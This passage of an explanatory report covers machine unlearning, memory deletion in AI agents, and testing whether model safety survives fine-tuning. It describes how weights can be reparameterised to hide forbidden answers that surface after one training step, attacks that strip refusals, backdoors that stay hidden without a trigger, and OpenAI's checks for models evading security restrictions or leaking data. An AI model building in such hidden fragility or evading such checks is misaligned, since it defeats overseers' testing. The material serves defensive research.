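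GRAM also requires a developer to choose the subjects before training and to be able to separate them from everything else. Judging by Kimi, separating hacking could be hard. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

### Subtracting data with an old checkpoint

Filtering and GRAM can't help with a problem that nobody foresaw, such as a deletion request from someone whose record was in the training data. Returning to an earlier checkpoint and retraining would deal with it but may be very expensive. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, propose a cheaper use of the checkpoint, which they call Model State Arithmetic (MSA). The developer takes a checkpoint from before the model saw the unwanted data and trains it briefly on that data alone. The resulting change in the weights is an estimate of what the data did to the finished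 model, and the developer subtracts it:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{final}} - \alpha\,(\theta_1-\theta_0)$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the checkpoint's weights, $\theta_1$ is the same weights after the brief training, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the correction. If a weight goes from 0.50 to 0.58 in the brief training and is 0.90 in the finished model, its new value with $\alpha=1$ is 0.82. The developer can also add a similar estimate for a sample of data worth keeping. The amount of computation grows with the size of the forget set, not the size of the whole training set.

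MSA did well on RESTOR, the benchmark in which a model learns falsehoods about famous people. The falsehoods had lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 64.8% to 44.3%. MSA restored it to 64.0%, while the unlearning method NPO reached only 48.5%. The comparison may somewhat overstate MSA's advantage, because NPO recovered far more accuracy in one of RESTOR's original experiments, which used a slightly older Llama model.

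The results on TOFU's fictional authors are more mixed. The researchers used OLMo-2-7B, a model with published checkpoints, and removed 20 of the 200 authors. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was closest to the true answer, to the answer of a model that had never seen those authors, or to a wrong answer.

| Method | Forgot the true answer | Answered like the model without the data | Kept the other authors |
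|---|---|---|---|
| MSA, checkpoint from just before the data | 84% | 42% | 82% |
| MSA, checkpoint about 3.5 trillion tokens earlier | 78% | 31% | 64% |
| NPO | 71% | 30% | 76% |
| RMU | 92% | 8% | 94% |

RMU removed more of the targeted knowledge and preserved more of the rest, but the resulting model often refused to answer, which can reveal whose data the developer removed. MSA came closer to the behavior of a model trained without the data, though even its best version matched that model on fewer than half of the questions.

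University of Maryland's *UMD Team Develops Precise ‘Undo Button’ for AI Memory* says that the technique remained effective even with very early checkpoints. That was true on RESTOR, but on TOFU, the model with the earliest checkpoint lost much of the knowledge about authors that it should have kept.

A checkpoint saved after the model saw the data is of little use. In another test, the researchers trained a small Llama model on data about the authors and then on about 20 million tokens of ordinary web text. MSA reached a forget quality of up to 0.70 out of 1 with a checkpoint saved before the author data, but practically zero with one saved between the author data and the web text.

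A company therefore has to keep suitable checkpoints and a record of when the model saw which data. It also needs the unwanted data, at least until it has processed the deletion request. Finding a suitable checkpoint is easy for a customer's fine-tuning, because the company can use the model from before the update. It is harder for a document that appeared many times throughout pretraining, since only a very early checkpoint would predate every copy. Old checkpoints are also a privacy risk, as they may contain records that other people have since asked the company to delete.

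As with other approximate unlearning, good scores right after the subtraction don't show that the information will stay away after further training.

### Keeping private data outside the weights

A clinic's assistant can look up patients' records in a database when a doctor asks, instead of learning them, so the clinic can later delete a record without changing the model. Agents that remember their users work similarly, with a searchable memory of past conversations. In two benchmarks from October 2026, deletion often failed in such systems, though it ought to be simple.

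Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, tested what happens when a user tells an agent to forget something. They put 135 such requests into long synthetic conversations and tried six memory systems, as well as models that reread the whole conversation each time. An agent passed a request only if the information was gone, attempts to extract it failed, and the agent still remembered unrelated facts and could learn new ones. The best system passed two of the 135 requests (1.5%).

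The standard is strict because one wrong answer fails a request, but many systems rarely attempted deletion at all. The simplest one stored "please forget my address" as another message beside the address. Another condensed each stretch of conversation into notes once and never edited them. Some systems keep the same fact as an original message, an extracted fact and a compressed note, so deleting one copy leaves the others. LangMem did delete facts, but when it ran on one of the models, it also lost facts that nobody had asked it to forget.

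A provider could avoid many of these failures with a delete button that removes a message and everything the software has derived from it. *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) assumes such a button and finds that a deleted secret can still be pieced together from other items in memory, even when none of them reveals it alone. For example, a user might tell an assistant that their company has hired a firm owned by the finance chief's wife, then ask it to forget this. The software deletes the message and all notes based on it. But a contract elsewhere in the memory names the firm, a filing names its owner, and messages about a dinner and a staff list reveal that her husband is the finance chief.

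The team designed 456 such secrets and hid the clues in fictional conversations averaging nearly 2,900 messages. They measured recovery both by asking the assistant, which used its normal search, and by giving the same model all the surviving clues. In the cleanup, a language model chose ten more messages to delete out of the twenty that the search had found. The ranges cover four language models.

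| Memory design | Assistant answers after deletion | Clues suffice after deletion | Assistant answers after cleanup | Clues suffice after cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages, unchanged | 57–60% | 96–99% | 8–11% | 41–46% |
| Whole sessions, unchanged | 17–29% | 97–99% | 4–11% | 54–64% |
| Messages plus daily summaries (MemoryBank) | 40–44% | 93–99% | 13–17% | 72–76% |
| Rewritten narratives (Nemori) | 53–65% | 85–94% | 25–33% | 52–57% |
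| Condensed summaries only (LightMem) | 63–77% | 89–94% | 20–23% | 39–43% |

The cleanup failed mostly because the search retrieves messages that resemble the request, so it can miss a clue such as a dinner invitation when the request is about a contract. The twenty messages it found included only about half of the clues. Summaries can't be the main cause, because the first two designs store only original messages. Deleting three well-chosen messages would have been enough for the average secret. Searching more widely helped, and Zhang and colleagues suggest following the names of people and firms from one message to the next.

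The percentages are a poor guide to how often this happens to real users, because the researchers designed every secret to be worked out from the clues. Many real secrets, such as passwords, leave no such clues. But testing deletion by asking the assistant can miss secrets that are still recoverable. In the first design, the assistant answered about one question in ten after the cleanup, although more than four secrets in ten could still be worked out from the surviving messages. A better search tool could later make those secrets available again, even if the provider changed neither the model nor the stored messages.

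## How can a developer test whether protection will survive the next update?

To learn whether a model's protections will survive an update, a developer has to update a copy of the model and test the copy. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proved that no amount of questioning the original model can show how it will answer after one more training step.

### Two models that answer alike

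The proof rests on two definitions. Let $\mathcal{O}$ be a set of forbidden pairs, each consisting of a question $x$ and an answer $y$ that the model must not give. A model $f_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ is aligned if

$$f_\theta(x)\neq y\quad\text{for every }(x,y)\in\mathcal{O}$$

The second definition adds an update dataset $\mathcal{V}$. The model is robustly aligned for $\mathcal{V}$ if it still gives none of the forbidden answers after one training step of any size on this dataset. This is a modest requirement, since ordinary fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands of steps.

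The theorem shows that an aligned model is not necessarily robustly aligned, and that no amount of questioning the model before an update can establish that it is. This holds for any forbidden set and any update dataset, apart from some degenerate cases.

A model with only two weights shows why. It computes $f(x)=w_2\cdot w_1\cdot x$. Model A has $w_1=1$ and $w_2=1$, while model B has $w_1=10$ and $w_2=0.1$. The product is 1 in both cases, so the two models give the same answer to every question. Now suppose both take a step of size 0.1 on an example with $x=1$ and an error signal of 1, which means that the error grows by 1 for each unit the answer grows. The gradient for each weight is then the value of the other weight:

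| | New $w_1$ | New $w_2$ | New answer at $x=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | $1-0.1\cdot 1=0.9$ | $1-0.1\cdot 1=0.9$ | 0.81 |
| Model B | $10-0.1\cdot 0.1=9.99$ | $0.1-0.1\cdot 10=-0.9$ | about −8.99 |

If negative answers at $x=1$ are forbidden, both models are aligned before the step. Model A is also robustly aligned for this update, because a step of any size $\alpha$ gives $(1-\alpha)^2$, which is never negative. Model B is not robustly aligned, but a tester who could only ask the models questions before the step could not have told them apart.

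Real networks have matrices in place of the two weights. Multiplying one matrix by an invertible matrix and the next by its inverse leaves every answer unchanged but alters the gradients. Bakman and colleagues show that someone can choose this invertible matrix so that the model gives any chosen forbidden answer after a single training step. They also prove that the number of forbidden answers someone can hide in a model this way may grow in proportion to the number of spare weights.

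The theorem doesn't cover a tester who can see the weights. Such a tester would notice the 10 and the 0.1 in model B, but knowing which imbalances matter is much harder in a model with billions of weights.

### Models built to fail

The team built fragile versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B to see whether language models can behave like model B. These versions passed ordinary tests of privacy, safety and honesty, but a single training step on harmless data could undo all three. The table shows the results for the fragile Llama models. The leak score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the model revealed about invented authors it was supposed to have forgotten.

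| Data used for the one step | Safe answers to harmful requests | Correct trivia answers | Leak score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.4% | 54.9% | 0 |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 9.4% | 8.1% | 1 |
| General instructions (Dolly) | 22.3% | 52.6% | 1 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 92.3% | 54.9% | 0 |

The ordinary Llama model hardly changed under the same steps, giving at least 97% safe answers each time. The experiment shows that testing a model before an update can't rule out this kind of failure, but it doesn't estimate how often ordinary models fail this way. Bakman and colleagues say they don't know whether such extreme fragility arises in normal training. Unlike models A and B, the fragile and sound models didn't behave identically before the update, so a broad enough set of questions might have exposed the fragile ones. The result is probably most worrying for a company that downloads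 a model from a supplier it has no reason to trust.

As the last row of the table shows, a developer who tested only a maths update would have approved the fragile Llama models. Maths data also did little damage in the contextual privacy experiments and in most of Cao and colleagues' work on refusals, so a test that uses only maths is likely to make protection look more durable than it is.

### Designing the test

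A practical post-update test could work like this:

1. Measure the original model.
2. Apply several plausible updates, each to a fresh copy. They might include the customer's own data, general instructions, emotional conversations and compression to fewer bits.
3. Repeat each training run with different random seeds.
4. Measure harmful answers, extraction, contextual privacy and the abilities the customer wants.
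5. Where possible, do the same to a control model that never saw the data in question.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built *TamperBench*, a set of tools that covers much of this for refusals. They note that developers often evaluate safety only on the original model. They put 21 open-weight models through nine kinds of change, from harmless fine-tuning to deliberate attacks, and tried 40 training settings for each pairing of model and change. For each pairing, they then picked the setting that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on a general-knowledge test by more than 10%. For every model, at least one kind of change raised its score above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1.

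That is a worst case, found by searching for the updates that do the most damage, which are mostly attacks. It suits a developer about to publish a model's weights, who can't control what others will do with them. A provider that runs the training itself mainly needs to know whether protection survives the updates its customers are likely to request, and it can limit its search to the settings it offers.

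*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) recommends that such a provider choose the training settings by how well the model learns the customer's task. In experiments with four small models, harmful answers generally became more common during the first two passes through the data and rarer in later ones. Accuracy on the task was usually highest after the last pass, so a customer would use the model from that point. Testing an earlier version could have made the update look more dangerous than it was.

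Results also depend on who runs the test. Hossain and colleagues cite a review of defences against deliberate retraining. Inventors often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while independent testers find that the best withstand several hundred.

### Harmful answers

Developers usually count harmful answers by sending a few hundred harmful requests to the model and having a second model, often called a guard, judge the replies. Even with a perfect guard, a model that answers 300 requests without a failure could still have a true failure rate of about 1%, because a model with that rate would pass such a test about one time in twenty ($0.99^{300}\approx 0.05$).

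Guards also make mistakes, and an update can change how many they make. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 4 billion weights on multiple-choice science questions. The fine-tuned model then answered many harmful requests with a single letter. Such replies can't help anyone do harm, but the guard rated many of them unsafe. This problem is unlikely in models trained with general instructions, but even on those models, a guard that looked for harmful content sometimes disagreed with a judge that looked for refusals.

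In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) measured how much a guard can overstate harm. They fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion weights, on harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese. The guard flagged 5.2% of Korean answers to harmful requests before fine-tuning and 17.9% after, with no detected change in English. The rise was about as large when they left Korean out of the training data. A company that checked only English, or only the languages it had trained on, could have missed the rise.

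Three native Korean speakers from outside the team then read answers from one of the training runs, without knowing which came from the fine-tuned model. All three found more unsafe answers after fine-tuning, with increases of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 percentage points, compared with 14.1 for the guard. So fine-tuning did make the model less safe, but the guard overstated the increase. A developer can check for this with little extra work by also running the guard on answers to harmless requests, as the same study did. In Korean, the share of these answers that the guard flagged rose by 5.5 points after fine-tuning, which suggests that it was reacting partly to the new style of answering.

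A developer can't subtract those 5.5 points and treat the remainder as real harm, because the guard may make different errors on harmful and harmless requests. But a large shift on harmless requests is a good reason to pay people to read the responses.

### Extraction

In an extraction test, the developer prompts the model for specific records and counts how many it outputs. Failing to extract a record doesn't prove that it is gone.

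The control model matters most because it helps separate recall from guessing. Suppose a copy gives 4 of 100 private email addresses before an update and 12 after it. A control that never saw those addresses goes from 3 to 9 because the update makes it better at guessing them from names. Six of the eight additional addresses may therefore be guesses, and only two are evidence of recall. Without the control, the developer would conclude that the update had restored recall of all eight, four times as many as the evidence supports.

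The result of a test can also depend on which records it uses. In one version of the experiments on forgotten email addresses, Li and colleagues recovered 61.3% of addresses that resembled the person's name but only 2.0% of random pairings. A sensible test includes both kinds, because using only random strings would have made the risk look small, and using only name-based addresses would have exaggerated the danger to account numbers.

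A control is easy to make for a customer's fine-tuning but rarely available for pretraining data. As a substitute, a developer who plans ahead can plant invented records in the pretraining data, keep a similar set out, and compare the recovery rates of the two sets. The invented records have to resemble real ones in form and in how often they appear, or the developer can infer little about real people's data.

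### Contextual privacy and ability

Goel and colleagues, who found that harmless fine-tuning can destroy contextual privacy, give a definition that a developer can turn into a test. Let $C$ be a situation in which the model holds private information that it should not pass on. Privacy has collapsed if

$$\mathbb{E}_{C}\left[P_{\text{new}}(\text{leak}\mid C)-P_{\text{old}}(\text{leak}\mid C)\right]>\tau$$

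while the model's scores on ordinary safety and ability tests have changed by no more than a small amount $\varepsilon$. In words, the average probability of a leak has risen by more than the limit $\tau$, and the usual tests haven't noticed.

The developer has to choose $\tau$, and an average can hide leaks concentrated in one kind of information. If a model starts to leak in 10 of 500 situations, the average rises by only 2 percentage points, even if all ten concern medical records. Separate results for each kind of information would reveal this. The scenarios also reflect their writers' ideas of what is appropriate, so a hospital or a bank would need to add its own scenarios. This kind of test does not measure leaks of memorized data, because it supplies the private information in the prompt.

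Ability tests help developers interpret other test results. A model that produces nonsense may refuse nothing and still be harmless, or leak nothing because it can no longer answer. Nikkumbh and colleagues had to consider such general damage because fine-tuning had lowered Tiny Aya's general answer quality from 6.32 to 5.89 on a seven-point scale. They made random changes to the weights, as large as those from fine-tuning, and found no detectable rise in flagged Korean answers, so the size of the change alone couldn't explain the lost refusals.

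A single ability test may be enough for a first look. When general knowledge fell by at least 10% in TamperBench, most other ability scores also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. The harmfulness tests agreed less closely, with correlations between 0.54 and 0.71, so a developer has more reason to use several of them.

Since a backdoor stays hidden without its trigger, the test can only supplement checks on where the data came from.

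### Why one pass is not enough

A pass covers only the updates that were tested. The fragile Llama models passed after a training step on maths but failed after one on general instructions. Even ordinary fine-tuning on the same data can give quite different results with a different random seed, so the developer has to test the exact copy it will deploy, however well a similar copy did.

The theorem also applies to the new model that the update creates. A hospital's assistant might keep all its protections through an update on appointment letters and then lose them in the next update, on patient complaints. Testing several likely updates in advance can reveal which kinds are risky, but it can't replace testing after each real update.

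### What providers test before release

Companies that sell fine-tuning can screen the customer's data, check the finished model, or both. Screening alone isn't enough, because carefully made training data can get past it, as Hossain and colleagues note, and harmless data can do damage too. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned five OpenAI models, and some of the resulting models shared private information in nearly every scenario. Whatever checks OpenAI applied did not stop the researchers from using those models in their experiments.

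Providers document more about their own releases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into research, staff use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes the reviews between these stages, which assess both the model and its safeguards. Before staff can use a model outside its isolated research environment, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get around security restrictions. It also replays records of past programming work to see how the model tends to behave. While staff use the model, OpenAI watches especially for attempts to send confidential information to unauthorized recipients.

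Before a public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests, attacks its most advanced models with an automated system and publishes the results in a document called a system card. Outside groups also test the most capable models. OpenAI also reviews the warnings from when staff were using the model to see whether the underlying model's behaviour has changed.

Smaller updates can also get a full assessment. GPT-6.2 is only a point release, but OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has its own sections on staff use, dangerous capabilities and safeguards. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, which would add a check before an update to the one after it.

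In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit California law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating. It must revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk. An update could make a model more likely to reveal private information without giving it new capabilities, so it is unclear whether that change alone would trigger a revision.

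Outside testers have complained that they see models too late. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), testers often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo, a company that tests AI systems, wants evaluators to work inside the companies that develop models, with the same access as employees. In November 2026, OpenAI started a trial of this with Apollo and three other groups, which it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

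In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that a company register a hash of a new checkpoint's exact weights with an auditor, then wait at least ten days before using that checkpoint for anything except safety tests. The post leaves open whether the wait could start from an earlier, sufficiently similar checkpoint. The two-weight example is a reason for caution, because models A and B would look identical to anyone who compared only their answers.

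All these reviews cover models the provider has trained. They can't show what will happen after a customer fine-tunes the model, because that version doesn't exist at the time of the review.

### Models that keep learning

So far, each update has had an end, after which a developer could test the result. A model that learns during use has no such point. It might change its weights a little after every conversation, or write notes to a memory that affects its later answers. Test results can therefore be out of date within a day.

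Testing beforehand is also harder, because a developer can fill a memory with invented conversations but can't easily imitate the connected experiences that months of real work leave behind. Screening becomes weaker because the data arrive one piece at a time, and an attacker can spread false material over many harmless-looking conversations. The model may also learn things that the developer had filtered out of its pretraining data. If many users share one memory, one user's secret could reach the others.

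One proposal is to limit how far updates can move the model from the version that passed the tests. This makes the earlier results more informative, but a limit on the weights alone is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour can change. If the limit in the two-weight example were a total movement of 0.2, and one training step moved each model by the full amount, model A's answer at $x=1$ would fall from 1 to about 0.74, and model B's would fall to about −1. The developer would also have to limit changes in behaviour, and can measure those only on the questions it thought to ask.

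Storing what the model learns as readable text would help more, because a person or program can inspect a note and trace it to a conversation. Deleting a note may still leave clues behind, but the developer can search for them.

A developer could also regularly retrain the model on its intended values and conduct, perhaps with a short session every day before the model is used again. This might restore refusals that had weakened, but it would not remove a private address or a false fact that the model had learned in the meantime unless the training targeted that item. The retraining is also an update, so it needs testing too.

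A developer could also split continuous learning into separate updates. The model in use would stay fixed while a copy learned from the day's conversations, and the copy would replace it only after passing the post-update test. That test has to compare the copy with the original model as well as the previous day's. If the developer checks only against the previous day's model and accepts any loss below 2 percentage points, a model that loses half a point a day will pass every time and be 30 points worse after 60 days.

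The main obstacle is the amount of testing required. A provider with 10,000 customers, each with a model that learns separately, would have to run 10,000 such tests a day. It could test a small sample daily and each model in full once a month, but if a model started leaking the day after its full test, the leak might go unnoticed for weeks.
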